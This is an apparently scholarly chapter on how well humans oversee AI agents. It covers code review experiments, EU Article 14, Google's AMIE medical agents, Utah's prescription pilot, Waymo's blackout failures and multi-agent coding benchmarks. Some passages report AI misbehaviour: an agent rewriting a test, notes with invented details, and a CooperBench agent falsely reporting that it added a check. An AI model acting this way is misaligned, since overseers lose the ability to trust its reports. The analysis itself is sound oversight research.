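Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that overseeing agents wears down the skills that oversight needs, and they list measures that developers and employers could take. The list covers the options well, but it doesn't give effect sizes or estimate how much time each measure would take. The silent-defect experiment didn't test any of these measures either, but it helps show which ones address the point where reviews failed.

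Whether extra checking is worthwhile depends on how common silent defects are. Let $q$ be the probability of a silent defect, $\Delta$ the increase in the chance of fixing it, $L$ the minutes lost later if it survives, and $m$ the extra minutes of review. The extra review saves time on average when

$$q\,\Delta\,L > m$$

Suppose five more minutes of review raise the chance of a fix by 40 percentage points. In the experiment, one task in three had a silent defect, so the extra review would save time on average if a missed defect wasted more than about 38 minutes. If only one task in twenty has a silent defect, the threshold rises to 250 minutes. At that defect rate, a one-minute check with the same benefit would lower the threshold to 50 minutes. A general instruction to review everything more carefully therefore takes a lot of time for its benefit, and people who ignore it are sometimes being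 reasonable.

**Targeted tests** have the best support, and they can be quick (the refund test takes one line and perhaps a minute). Participants fixed the fault in 26 of the 35 cases where they had produced evidence of it, and in 2 of the 36 where they had not. This is partly true by definition, because finding a fault usually requires some evidence of it, and better programmers probably choose better tests. Still, it suggests that reviewers mostly need help deciding what to test. Dissanayake and colleagues propose showing which requirements the passing checks leave untested. Magentic-UI's users did not catch more errors when they had a list of requirements, so the display may have to prompt reviewers to run a test as well as show the gap.

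Reviewers can **record an independent judgement first**, before they see the AI's answer. Mitchell and colleagues connect this to experiments on "cognitive forcing", including one by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), and warn that users may dislike systems that reduce over-reliance. For a coding task, a complete independent answer would mean writing the code, which removes the reason for delegating it. A quicker version is to write down a few expected results before opening the agent's work, such as "a charge of 50 and a refund of 50 leave zero". This also divides the labour, since the person decides what the code should do and the agent writes it. Written predictions might also help reviewers avoid misreading evidence, because a total of 50 is harder to overlook next to a prediction of zero. None of the experiments discussed here tested this version.

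**Reviewing in logical batches** means the agent finishes a connected piece of work before a person reviews it as a whole. This should reduce approval fatigue, and it would let the reviewer see the date-fixing agent's new function alongside the rewritten test. But participants in the silent-defect experiment already reviewed one complete function at a time and missed most of the faults, so batching seems unlikely to be enough. It can also make an early mistake harder to fix if the agent has built other work on it.

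**Deliberate pauses** have only indirect support. Participants spent 62% of their time not typing on tasks where they fixed the silent defect, and 43% on tasks where they missed it. They may have been reading or thinking, but an enforced wait doesn't make anyone do either. A three-minute delay on 20 reviews a day would take an hour. These short tasks provide no evidence about rest breaks, which are meant to reduce fatigue over a long session.

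Mitchell and colleagues also suggest planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether reviewers catch them. Airport security tests baggage screeners in a similar way. This method measures detection directly, which confidence ratings evidently do not, and heart rate, breathing and eye movements were not reliable substitutes in the experiment. However, collecting enough results for a precise estimate takes time. A reviewer who catches 4 of 10 planted errors could plausibly have a true detection rate anywhere from 17% to 69%. The planted errors must also be removed before release, and employees may reasonably object to being tested in secret.

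The broader claim that oversight erodes the overseer's skills is less certain than these individual problems. Participants improved between rounds, and those with more experience of agents did no worse than the others. A single session cannot measure a loss of skill over years, so neither result rules one out. A related concern is that if a company trained its agent on what users accept, all 43 surviving defects in this experiment would have counted as successes.

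### What EU law expects of a human overseer

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, a category that includes many systems for hiring and credit scoring. An ordinary coding agent usually falls outside it. According to the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to

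- understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies;
- remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on its output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output;
- stop the system safely.

These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, sets their start date at 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring. The duties start on 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. Systems on the market before the relevant date are generally covered only if their design later changes significantly.

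Late technical standards were one reason for the delay. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline, updated in October 2026, only one standard for high-risk systems had appeared by then, and it covers quality management. Companies therefore still lack an official standard on how to make oversight effective.

Most of the listed abilities would have been easy to provide in the silent-defect experiment. Participants could inspect the code, question the agent and override it, and they knew that the checks were incomplete. After the first round, they also knew how many of their own solutions had failed. They still missed almost half of the silent defects in the second round, and their confidence hardly changed. A stop button would not have helped them with the defects they missed, because they saw no reason to press it.

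For some biometric identifications, Article 14 goes further and requires two competent people to verify the result separately. As a rough estimate from the experiment, if two people had reviewed each task independently at the success rates in the table of tasks, at least one would have fixed the defect about 59% of the time, compared with 40% for one person. Review time would double. The gain would be smallest for the Conflicts defect, which reviewers fixed least often, with the chance of a fix rising only from 8% to 16%.

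These findings therefore don't show that the law's expectation can be met, but they don't rule it out. Nine of 12 people fixed the billing defect, advanced programmers did much better than beginners, and overseers of a high-risk system could have more training and more at stake than laboratory volunteers. The experiment provides the strongest evidence against a narrow reading of Article 14, under which a warning about over-reliance and a way to override the system would be enough. The article requires *effective* oversight but sets no detection rate, so a provider that wanted to demonstrate effectiveness would have to choose a rate and test its overseers on realistic errors.

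## Physicians supervising a diagnostic agent

Physicians who check an agent's work have more training and more at stake than the volunteers who missed planted defects in code, and the law holds them responsible for the decisions they approve. Google built a version of its medical research agent, AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer), around that responsibility. AMIE interviews patients by text chat and works out what may be wrong with them. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a guardrailed version, g-AMIE, which conducts the interview alone but leaves every diagnosis and treatment decision to a physician. The paper calls this asynchronous oversight because the physician reviews the case after the interview.

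### From the interview to the decision

Suppose a patient reports stomach pain and nausea. g-AMIE first asks about the symptoms, past illnesses, medicines and family history. Once it has enough information to list possible diagnoses, it asks questions that help tell them apart, such as whether the pain gets worse after a fatty meal. It then summarises what it has learned, invites corrections and explains that a physician will receive the conversation.

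During the interview, g-AMIE must not give individual medical advice, which Vedadi and colleagues define as a diagnosis or a recommendation tailored to the patient. Worried patients ask for such advice, and a model trained to be helpful may give it. A second agent therefore checks every reply before the patient sees it and can rewrite it up to three times. When one simulated patient asked about cancer, g-AMIE acknowledged the worry but declined to discuss specific possibilities.

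Deciding which statements count as advice is hard. Three medical students labelled 1,309 turns from older AMIE conversations and agreed on 80% of them. The underlying model identified advice with 96% accuracy, but this figure is probably too high because the researchers had tuned the model's instructions on the same conversations and took the final labels from the two students who agreed most.

After the interview, a third agent writes a SOAP note, a standard medical format with four parts.

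- **Subjective** covers what the patient reports, such as when the pain began.
- **Objective** covers measurements, such as a temperature the patient took at home.
- **Assessment** lists the possible diagnoses in order of likelihood, with reasons.
- **Plan** sets out tests, treatment, referrals and follow-up.

The agent writes the first two parts before the others so that the diagnosis builds on recorded facts. It finishes with a draft message to the patient. An early omission can therefore affect everything after it. In one case, g-AMIE missed the patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and so rated gallbladder inflammation as less likely.

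The physician reads the case, edits whatever needs changing, and either sends the message or requests a follow-up consultation. The patient receives no diagnosis or plan until the physician decides.

### The review screen

Google's researchers designed the screen, called the clinician cockpit, with ten outpatient physicians who had 6 to more than 30 years of experience. Each physician joined an hour-long video call. The first half was an interview about how they take over a patient's care and reach decisions. In the second half, they spent 20 minutes designing their own screen for supervising an agent, then explained their choices. All of them preferred the SOAP format, which matches their training. They also wanted to read the original conversation and edit the agent's notes.

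The finished screen shows the patient's main complaint at the top, the conversation on the left, the SOAP note in the middle and the draft message on the right. The conversation serves as a trace, so a physician who compares it with the note can discover that the agent left out the abdominal pain. However, the conversation lacks the answers to any questions the agent never asked.

Seven physicians who later used the screen in the study liked the familiar format but found editing mentally demanding, partly because they were writing for the patient, other clinicians and billing staff at once. They complained that g-AMIE often put the patient's history into one long paragraph. They also wanted more than two ways to end a review, including phoning the patient, ordering a test or calling an ambulance.

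### Sixty simulated consultations

Actors tested the workflow by playing patients in 60 scenarios with known diagnoses. Each actor went through the same scenario three times, once with g-AMIE, once with an early-career physician, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. The human clinicians worked by text under the same ban on individual advice and wrote the same kind of note. Twenty physicians with more experience then reviewed the cases without knowing who had conducted the interview, and a separate group of physicians rated the results.

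| Measure | g-AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Early-career physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews without individual advice | 90% | 92% | 72% |
| Listed warning signs covered | 64% | 52% | 40% |
| Leading diagnosis correct | 82% | 63% | 53% |
| Patient message accepted, with or without edits | 93% | 93% | 80% |
| Favourable rating for the whole case after review | 68% | 43% | 35% |

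Raters also scored g-AMIE's notes higher for readability, completeness and accuracy. Its notes contained invented details about as often as the clinicians misremembered something. An automatic grader running on Gemini 2.0 Flash, the same model as g-AMIE, produced the diagnostic accuracy figures. That could favour g-AMIE, although the human raters also preferred its diagnoses.

Vedadi and colleagues stress that the human clinicians in the table were unfamiliar with this workflow and that the study probably underestimates their abilities. Physicians learn to connect a patient's history to a diagnosis while taking it, and they normally share their conclusions with the patient. Here they had to type their questions and withhold their conclusions, without any training in doing so. The study shows that g-AMIE performs well in a workflow designed for an AI system, but not that it takes a better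 history than a physician in a clinic.

### What the physicians' edits changed

Across all three groups, the reviewing physicians saw a clinically significant reason to edit about 40% of the sections. With g-AMIE, they most often changed the plan. They added urgent tests or referrals, removed invented details and shortened long explanations.

However, the edits did not reliably improve the cases. The published rates for g-AMIE give the following results for diagnostic quality.

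| Effect of the physician's edits | Cases |
|---|---|
| Better diagnoses | 4 |
| No change in quality | 43 |
| Worse diagnoses | 13 |

Of the 17 edits that made a difference, only 4 (24%) were improvements. This is well below the 50% required by the override formula in the previous section, though strictly the formula applies only to choices between two options. The same reviewers improved the diagnoses in 12 of the early-career physicians' cases and 10 of the nurse practitioners' and physician assistants' cases.

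Part of this contrast could be regression to the mean, since a very good list of diagnoses has more room to get worse than a poor one. Edits also had mixed effects on plans, tending to make g-AMIE's proposed tests worse and its follow-up arrangements better. The raters may also have assumed a different clinical setting from the reviewers, who never learned whether the imaginary patient was in an emergency department or a family practice. Vedadi and colleagues expect training to improve the combined results, which is plausible but untested.

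Reviewing a g-AMIE case took about 60% of the physician time that a full text consultation had taken in an earlier AMIE study. This saving of 40% leaves out the cases that a physician sent for follow-up. If a full consultation counts as 1 and the 6.7% of cases without an approved message each need one, the average becomes

$$0.60 + 0.067 \times 1 \approx 0.67$$

The saving is then about a third. It would disappear if physicians sent 40% of patients for a full consultation. The estimate also comes from comparing two separate studies, and typed consultations are a poor guide to how long a physician needs in person.

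### AMIE in a Boston clinic

The first study of AMIE with real patients took place at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston between April and November 2025. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) describes 100 adults who chatted with AMIE up to five days before an urgent primary care appointment. This version ran on newer Gemini models and did not have g-AMIE's ban on medical advice. It told patients about possible diagnoses, with disclaimers, before their own physician had seen the case. A second physician watched each chat live through screen sharing and could stop it.

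The supervising physicians had instructions to stop a chat if they saw an immediate risk of harm to anyone, serious distress caused by the chat, or potential for clinical harm, or if the patient asked to end it. They never had to stop one. On three occasions they added or corrected something, for example when AMIE referred to a past operation as if it were in the future. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026), which covers the later journal version, reports corrections or additions in up to six chats.

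No stops in 100 chats is encouraging, but the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. At that rate, there would be a 5% chance of seeing none. The clinic had screened out emergencies, so the study didn't test whether AMIE can recognise one and send the patient to hospital. The clinic had also screened out pregnant patients and people with mental health complaints, and the patients who took part knew that a physician was watching.

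AMIE's list of up to seven diagnoses included the final one, or something very close, in 88 of the 98 cases with a completed appointment. Its first choice was right in 55. Raters who didn't know the source found AMIE's diagnoses and plans similar in overall quality to those of the patients' physicians, but rated the physicians' plans as more practical and cost-effective. The physicians had more information, because they could examine the patient and read the medical records, and many had also read AMIE's conversation.

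The workflow took a lot of staff time. A physician supervised every chat from start to finish, and a debriefing with the patient followed. Staff then had to email the transcript to the patient's own physician. In 16 of 60 completed surveys, that physician reported having had no chance to read it. Some physicians also disliked reviewing the same patient twice, first when the transcript arrived and again when they prepared for the appointment. Better integration with the clinic's records could remove much of this extra work, but it would not reduce the time spent on live supervision.

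When physicians did read the material, they found it helpful in 33 of 44 cases, and in 57% of cases they thought it had definitely or probably changed what they did in the appointment. *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships* (Schaekermann, 2026) announced the journal publication in October. The title's claim is based on surveys and interviews, because the study had no comparison group. Google has since launched a nationwide study of AI in virtual care.

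### Delay, long notes and anchoring

Asynchronous review avoids the main drawback of the Boston design. One physician can review several cases in a row, at a convenient time, while the agent interviews other patients. But the patient has to wait for an answer. A delay of several hours matters little for a mild rash but could be dangerous for chest pain, so the workflow needs a separate route for emergencies. Vedadi and colleagues describe a compromise already in use at Alan, a telehealth company, where a physician has to rate each of a chatbot's replies within 15 minutes. This shortens the wait, but the service again depends on a physician being available.

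Supervising physicians also took slightly longer to review g-AMIE's cases than the clinicians' cases, probably because g-AMIE's notes were considerably longer. The agent can write extra detail with almost no effort, but the physician needs time to read it. Shorter notes would risk omitting the one detail that matters, as shorter traces do in Magentic-UI.

A less visible risk is anchoring, in which the first diagnosis a physician sees influences their own too much. The supervisors in Boston warned about it, and it could have affected AMIE's measured accuracy. In 52 of the 98 cases, no diagnostic test had confirmed the final diagnosis. If a physician adopted a diagnosis from AMIE's list and wrote it in the patient's chart, the study would count AMIE as correct. The panel that determined the final diagnoses could not see AMIE's output, but it relied on charts written by physicians who could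 often see it.

The simulated study didn't measure anchoring either, because the reviewers never gave their own diagnosis before seeing the proposed one. The SOAP format would make it easy to get an independent judgement first, by hiding the assessment until the physician had entered a leading diagnosis. This would take a little longer and, given how the edits turned out, might also lead physicians to override good proposals more often.

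Showing the agent's reasoning seems unlikely to solve the problem. Brodeur and colleagues did not show physicians AMIE's reasoning traces because they were too long to read before an appointment. The researchers analysed the traces and found that AMIE's stated confidence rose during the conversation whether or not its diagnosis was right, so it was not a useful warning of a wrong diagnosis.

### Keeping the physician in charge

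The case for full physician control rests on practical and legal grounds as well as average accuracy. A physician can examine the patient, knows what the local clinic can offer, and may notice a rare but dangerous mistake that hardly affects an average over 60 cases. Patients usually can't make these checks themselves. Brodeur and colleagues cite earlier research in which people could not reliably tell adequate medical advice from inadequate. Diagnoses and treatment plans are also regulated activities that licensed professionals must review and approve, as Stutz and Harris (2025) explain in *Enabling physician-centered oversight for AMIE*.

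But responsibility alone doesn't make the review effective. Reviewers in the simulated study were told to act as if they would be accountable for the outcome, yet raters judged that they had not edited the patient message appropriately in 43% of the cases. A physician's signature shows who is accountable, but it doesn't show which errors the physician catches.

### Prescription renewals in Utah

The argument for letting an agent act alone is strongest when the task is narrow and waiting also causes harm. When a patient renews a prescription, a clinician has already made the diagnosis and chosen the drug, so the remaining task is to check whether anything has since made the drug unsuitable. The state's announcement, published in Utah Policy as *Utah and Doctronic announce groundbreaking partnership for AI prescription medication renewals*, reports that renewals make up about 80% of all medication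 activity and that delays lead patients to miss doses.

Suppose an agent handles 1,000 prescription renewals and wrongly approves 5. Physicians who checked every case would catch 3 of the errors, but the wait would leave 20 patients without medicine for a few days. (These numbers are invented.) Whether the review is worthwhile depends on whether 3 unsuitable prescriptions would do more harm than 20 short gaps in treatment, which varies by drug.

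Utah is testing such an arrangement with an agent from Doctronic. Medical Economics' *Utah lets AI refill chronic prescriptions in state-backed pilot program* (2026) says the agent verifies the patient's identity, checks for reasons not to take the drug, and passes uncertain cases to a clinician. The agent can send approved renewals directly to a pharmacy. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the pilot excludes high-risk drugs and covers 30-, 60- or 90-day renewals of about 190 common ones.

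The agent does not start out entirely alone. Physicians review its output for the first 250 patients, according to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). This should reveal common problems but could easily miss rare ones. If one renewal in 1,000 caused serious harm, the chance of seeing at least one such case among 250 patients, with one renewal each, would be

$$1 - 0.999^{250} \approx 22\%$$

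*Utah Sandbox Approves AI Prescription Refills* (Yesil, 2026) reports the state's early data, in which reviewing physicians agreed with the agent in 91% of cases at first and 97% after a second review. Yesil points out that agreement measures compliance with a protocol and doesn't prove that patients are safe over time. The figures also don't separate refusals of safe renewals, which cause delays, from approvals of unsafe ones, which could injure someone.

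The pilot is controversial. Utah had to waive legal requirements to allow it, and the US Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in July the state's medical board wanted the pilot halted. One risk is that a renewal is sometimes the only time a clinician would notice that a patient's condition has changed, and a questionnaire can only ask about the new symptoms its designers thought of.

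The state still plans to reduce human review in stages if the pilot meets its safety thresholds. Another participant in its wider programme, Nolla Health, is preparing to go beyond renewals and handle first prescriptions for acne. The case for autonomy is weaker for first prescriptions, because someone still has to diagnose the condition and choose the drug.

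## Driverless taxis that ask remote staff for help

A driverless taxi that stops at a junction to wait for help needs it quickly, because the car is blocking the road. Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, runs thousands of driverless taxis that share a small pool of remote staff. Help normally arrives within seconds, but on 20 December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco led many of the cars to ask for help at about the same time, and the staff could not keep up.

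### Advice for a car that keeps driving

When a Waymo car comes to roadworks and can't tell which of two lanes the cones are closing, it can ask a remote worker, according to Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024). The worker sees live video from the car's cameras and a 3D picture of what the car perceives, and can rewind the video. They can answer the question, tell the car to use a particular lane or, in the hardest cases, propose a path. The car stays in control of the driving and can reject the advice. It also keeps working on the problem while it waits, and usually solves it before anyone answers.

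In a February 2026 letter to Senator Edward Markey, Waymo's head of operations, Ryan McNamara, explains that remote staff work from a common pool instead of watching particular cars. Each request goes to a free worker with the right certification, who then returns to the pool.

Remote driving differs from giving advice because a person steers and brakes in real time. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's staff, cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. Advice can arrive later than that because the car avoids collisions by itself. Tesla lets its staff drive a car remotely at up to 10 mph. Waymo says it has never used remote driving. It has a tool for moving a stopped car onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 mph, but nobody has used it outside training.

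Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, doubts that the line is so clear. He argues in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* that a person who supplies even one additional input may count as a driver. For the power cut, what a car does when the advice doesn't come mattered more than whether the remote staff count as drivers.

### The evening of the power cut

Nearly a third of San Francisco lost power, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns. But sometimes a car asked a remote staff member to confirm that it could cross, and waited for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) describes these confirmations as a precaution that dated from the early days of the service and had worked during smaller power cuts.

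The timeline below combines Waymo's account to the state regulator (Waymo, 2026) with the city's records in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (SFMTA, 2026).

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| From noon | Cars meet dark lights and cross without notable trouble |
| 2:20 pm | Firefighters reach the substation behind the power cut and have to move a Waymo out of the way |
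| About 5 pm | Confirmation requests rise far above normal, and answers slow down |
| 5:14 pm | An ambulance sets out; a stopped Waymo delays it by 40 minutes |
| 5:43 pm | Dispatchers call Waymo about a car blocking a fire crew, and are still on hold ten minutes later |
| 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its ride service |
| 6 to 8 pm | Reports of incidents to the city peak |

At a city hearing in March, Waymo's product director, Chinmay Jain, blamed the scale of the blackout and the cars' caution at junctions where the traffic lights were out. The cars sent more requests as they met more of these junctions, according to The Voice of San Francisco. The surge in requests also came at about sunset, but Waymo's filing does not discuss whether darkness made the junctions harder to judge.

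Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area at some point. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which they could not proceed without outside help. Some later accounts mistook this figure for the number of cars. More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. Waymo points out that heavy traffic and other drivers caused some of the stops, and that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

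The city counted 42 incidents involving driverless cars, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of the 42, a stopped Waymo blocked a bus or other public transport vehicle, in one case for 41 minutes. These are probably undercounts, because city staff had more urgent work than filing reports.

Emergency dispatchers also called Waymo's hotline 31 times. They spent 2 hours and 36 minutes on these calls, mostly on hold, and one call lasted 53 minutes. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that Mayor Daniel Lurie eventually phoned Waymo's chief executive to get the cars off the road. Waymo later said that the surge in requests had delayed the hotline too, according to the county's transportation authority, SFCTA. Dispatchers therefore could not rely on the hotline to redirect the cars when they got stuck.

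Some robotaxis also blocked other robotaxis. Bryant Walker Smith, a law scholar writing for Stanford CIS, points out that clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult for a system that handles each car independently.

Fortune (2025) quotes Koopman as calling the episode an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. This seems mostly right, but the software contributed. Its rule that made cars wait for confirmation was reasonable for a small fleet but became risky as the fleet grew.

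### How many people the questions keep busy

The average number of staff a fleet keeps busy is roughly

$$\text{staff needed} \approx \frac{\text{requests per hour} \times \text{minutes per request}}{60}$$

In a hypothetical fleet of 1,000 cars, each car normally asks one question every two hours, and each answer takes 30 seconds. The fleet sends 500 requests an hour, which keep about 4 people busy. If a power cut makes every car ask ten times an hour, the fleet sends 10,000 requests an hour and needs about 83 people.

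On a normal day, the cars run into trouble at different times, so a small reserve of staff is enough. With ten staff, everyone would be busy for only about 1% of requests. This estimate assumes that the cars need help independently of one another. That assumption fails in a blackout, which causes many cars to ask for help at once.

Suppose the company has 20 staff on duty, twice the comfortable number, who together can answer 40 requests a minute. If each moving car asks for help every six minutes, 240 moving cars produce 40 requests a minute. The number of waiting cars would therefore grow until about 760 of the 1,000 were standing still, each waiting about 19 minutes for an answer.

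Such a surge is hard to see in the average load. If it lasted five hours and happened once a year, it would raise the annual average from 4.17 busy staff to 4.21.

The earlier rule for a single agent compares the expected loss from guessing with a fixed loss from asking. In a shared queue, however, each question also lengthens the wait for every car behind it, so a car that counts only its own delay will ask too often during a surge.

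### What Waymo disclosed

Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported on 9 January that Waymo was treating its stoppage figures as confidential. Waymo released the totals three weeks later, but not the length or location of each stop. The city wants those details for disaster planning.

According to McNamara's letter to Markey, about 70 remote assistance staff were on duty worldwide at any time, for a fleet of about 3,000 cars. Half were in Arizona and Michigan, and half in two cities in the Philippines. A specialised American team handled collisions and dealt with the police. On average, a car received an answer in "a matter of seconds". Markey had also asked for worst-case delays, which matter more in an emergency, but McNamara didn't give them.

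Waymo refused to disclose how often its cars ask for help, calling the figure a trade secret, though it said requests per mile had fallen. The other six companies Markey questioned also withheld their rates.

Without this figure, outsiders cannot tell what caused the December backlog, and each possible cause calls for a different remedy. If each of the 7,000 crossings at dark traffic lights had needed one 30-second answer, the total would have been about 58 hours of work. 70 people could have handled that within an hour, even if all the requests had arrived together. Since the crossings were spread over the day, something else must have contributed. Answers may have taken much longer than 30 seconds, cars may have asked repeatedly, few of the staff may have been free and certified for this type of request, or Waymo may have had fewer than 70 people on duty.

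### Whether the location of staff matters

Politicians of both parties have objected to Waymo's use of remote staff in the Philippines. Representative Buddy Carter, a Republican, asked the Department of Transportation to investigate, citing road safety and national security (Office of Representative Buddy Carter, 2026). Markey, a Democrat, objects that these workers need only a driving licence from their own country. His report also criticises the longer transmission delay from abroad, typically 250 milliseconds each way, compared with 150 from American sites. Waymo replies that it trains overseas staff on the road rules where its taxis operate, retests them every six months and gives the most complex tasks to its American team.

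Jain told the city hearing that the staff's location "had no implications" for the power cut, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). The figures support him at least on transmission delay, because an extra tenth of a second cannot explain stops of two minutes or more. City supervisors had better reason to press Waymo about staffing capacity, and the company could not say how many staff it had added for surges.

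In a separate case, federal investigators found that a Waymo car passed a school bus that had its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from a remote worker. Waymo and its competitors stress that their cars can reject unsafe advice. That ability protects against an answer that conflicts with what the car can see, such as a path through a cyclist. It helps less when the car asks for help because it can't interpret what it sees, since the car then has little basis for rejecting a wrong answer.

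### New rules and later incidents

California's motor vehicle department adopted new rules in April 2026. Since 1 July, companies have had to answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds. They must also direct their cars to leave an emergency zone within two minutes of an official order, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The department can also limit a company's fleet instead of suspending its permit.

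The 30-second limit applies to people calling the company, not to cars waiting for advice. The new reporting rules have a similar gap. Companies must report when a car is immobilised in a traffic lane and whether several of their cars were stuck at once. But the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) explains that a stop counts only if someone has to retrieve the car or drive it away. At most about 60 of the 1,593 stops in December would have qualified. The same paper confirms that remote staff may hold foreign licences.

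Waymo's cars have caused several obstructions since the power cut.

- In March 2026, a Waymo got in the way of the emergency response to a mass shooting in Austin, Texas. A police officer drove it away with the company's help, and Waymo says the episode lasted under three minutes, according to Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026).
- On 4 July, cars ran out of charge and blocked traffic in San Francisco, as Popa (2026), in *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4*, reports.
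- On 18 November, cars got stuck on flooded streets in the city. Waymo had already reduced its fleet before the storm and then paused the service, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*.

The Austin case shows how quickly help can come when a single car is in trouble. Running out of charge and flooding are more like the power cut, because they can affect many cars at once. None of these incidents tested Waymo's new handling of dark traffic lights.

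A recall in November covers how Waymo's cars behave at junctions where a person directs traffic by hand, according to Hogan in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*. Police directed traffic this way during the December power cut, so a car that crosses dark junctions more confidently also has to recognise an officer's signals.

### Fewer questions, more staff or a safer place to wait

Waymo's main change was to reduce the number of questions its cars ask. It can now mark an area as blacked out, and every car there uses that information to cross dark junctions with fewer confirmations. One human judgement can then replace some of the thousands of separate answers. If this cut requests in the invented fleet from ten an hour to one, about 8 staff would be busy instead of 83.

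The saving comes from giving the cars more autonomy. If staff would have corrected the car in one request out of a thousand, removing 9,000 requests an hour would leave nine mistakes uncorrected every hour, some of them harmless. Waymo has not published how often its staff refused a confirmation, so outsiders cannot tell how much protection the requests provided.

Spare staff would preserve the checks, but most of the 83 people would have little to do on an ordinary day. A company could keep some of them on call, but they would have to start quickly, because in December less than an hour passed between the surge in requests and the suspension of service. Waymo now alerts its operations team when requests about dark traffic lights suddenly rise, which should give on-call staff more time to respond.

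The third option is to make waiting safer. Waymo says its cars look for a place to pull over if they lose their connection to the staff, but in December answers were late and some cars stayed at the junction. *Aurora's Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) describes a broader fallback for the company's driverless trucks. If staff do not respond for any reason, the truck carries out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. A city street may have no free space at the kerb, especially when hundreds of cars need one at once, so a taxi would have to start looking before it reached the junction.

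A company can also take cars off the road before the queue builds up. Zoox, another robotaxi company, told Markey that it monitors how busy its remote staff are and reduces the number of available cars if necessary. In the invented blackout, 20 staff could support only about 260 cars without the queue growing, so the company would have to park nearly three-quarters of its fleet before the cars got stuck.

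## Coding agents working with other agents

Coding agents can get in each other's way when several of them work on one program, much as some stopped robotaxis blocked others during the San Francisco power cut. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which one developer asks an agent to make a sorting command ignore capital letters, and another developer asks a second agent to add descending order to the same command. The table shows how each version sorts three words.

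| Version of the command | Result |
|---|---|
| Original, which puts capitals first | Banana, apple, cherry |
| First agent's version | apple, Banana, cherry |
| Second agent's version | cherry, apple, Banana |
| Both changes together | cherry, Banana, apple |

Each agent's version is correct for its own request, but both replaced the same line, so a merge that keeps one version loses the other. A single agent that knew about both requests could have written one line that satisfied both.

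### Two agents against one

In *CooperBench*, Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured how often pairs of agents manage this, using 652 tasks they built from 12 open-source libraries. Each task has two features, and the researchers wrote a joint solution to prove that the two can work together. Each agent receives one feature and works in its own copy of the code, but can message its partner at any time. At the end, the researchers merge the two sets of changes and run the tests for both features.

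In January 2026, pairs of agents running on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5, with one feature assigned to each agent, succeeded on about 25% of the tasks. A single agent assigned both features succeeded roughly twice as often. This difference, called the coordination gap, is surprising because each agent in a pair has only half the work.

Larger groups did worse. On 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. Some decline is to be expected if every added agent brings another feature that has to work. If each agent had an independent 83% chance of success, the rates would be

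$$0.83^2 \approx 69\%, \qquad 0.83^3 \approx 57\%, \qquad 0.83^4 \approx 47\%$$

The measured rates fell faster than this, which suggests that extra agents also made each other's work harder.

The agents spent up to a fifth of their steps on messages. Messaging significantly reduced merge conflicts, where two agents change the same lines in different ways, for four of the five models, but it did not significantly raise success for any model. Agents that sent a plan in their first turn had conflicts in 29% of runs, compared with 52% for the others. Messages in runs without conflicts also included more line numbers and file names. The agents used these messages to agree on where each would edit, but often did not agree on what the code should do. In one case, two agents agreed on their line ranges but never discussed the values their code should use, and the merged program failed.

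### Three causes of failure

Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed runs and assigned each a main cause.

- **Wrong expectations of the partner (42%).** One agent explained its plan, but the other carried on as if that code would not exist. This happened even when both had named the places they would edit.
- **Broken commitments (32%).** An agent promised to add a check at particular lines and later reported that it had done so. The merged code did not contain the check.
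- **Poor communication (26%).** An agent asked which approach its partner preferred and got no answer. Both continued on assumptions that might not match.

A false report to a partner resembles a false self-report to a developer, but the partner had no log to check it against. The two agents also worked in separate copies, so the partner could not infer the other agent's goal from its behaviour, as an observer of legible robot motion can. Khatua and colleagues suggest that agents paste the relevant code into their messages so that the partner can check a promise. They also suspect that training plays a part, since models learn to distrust claims they cannot verify, such as a partner's, but they did not test this explanation.

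### Results with a newer model

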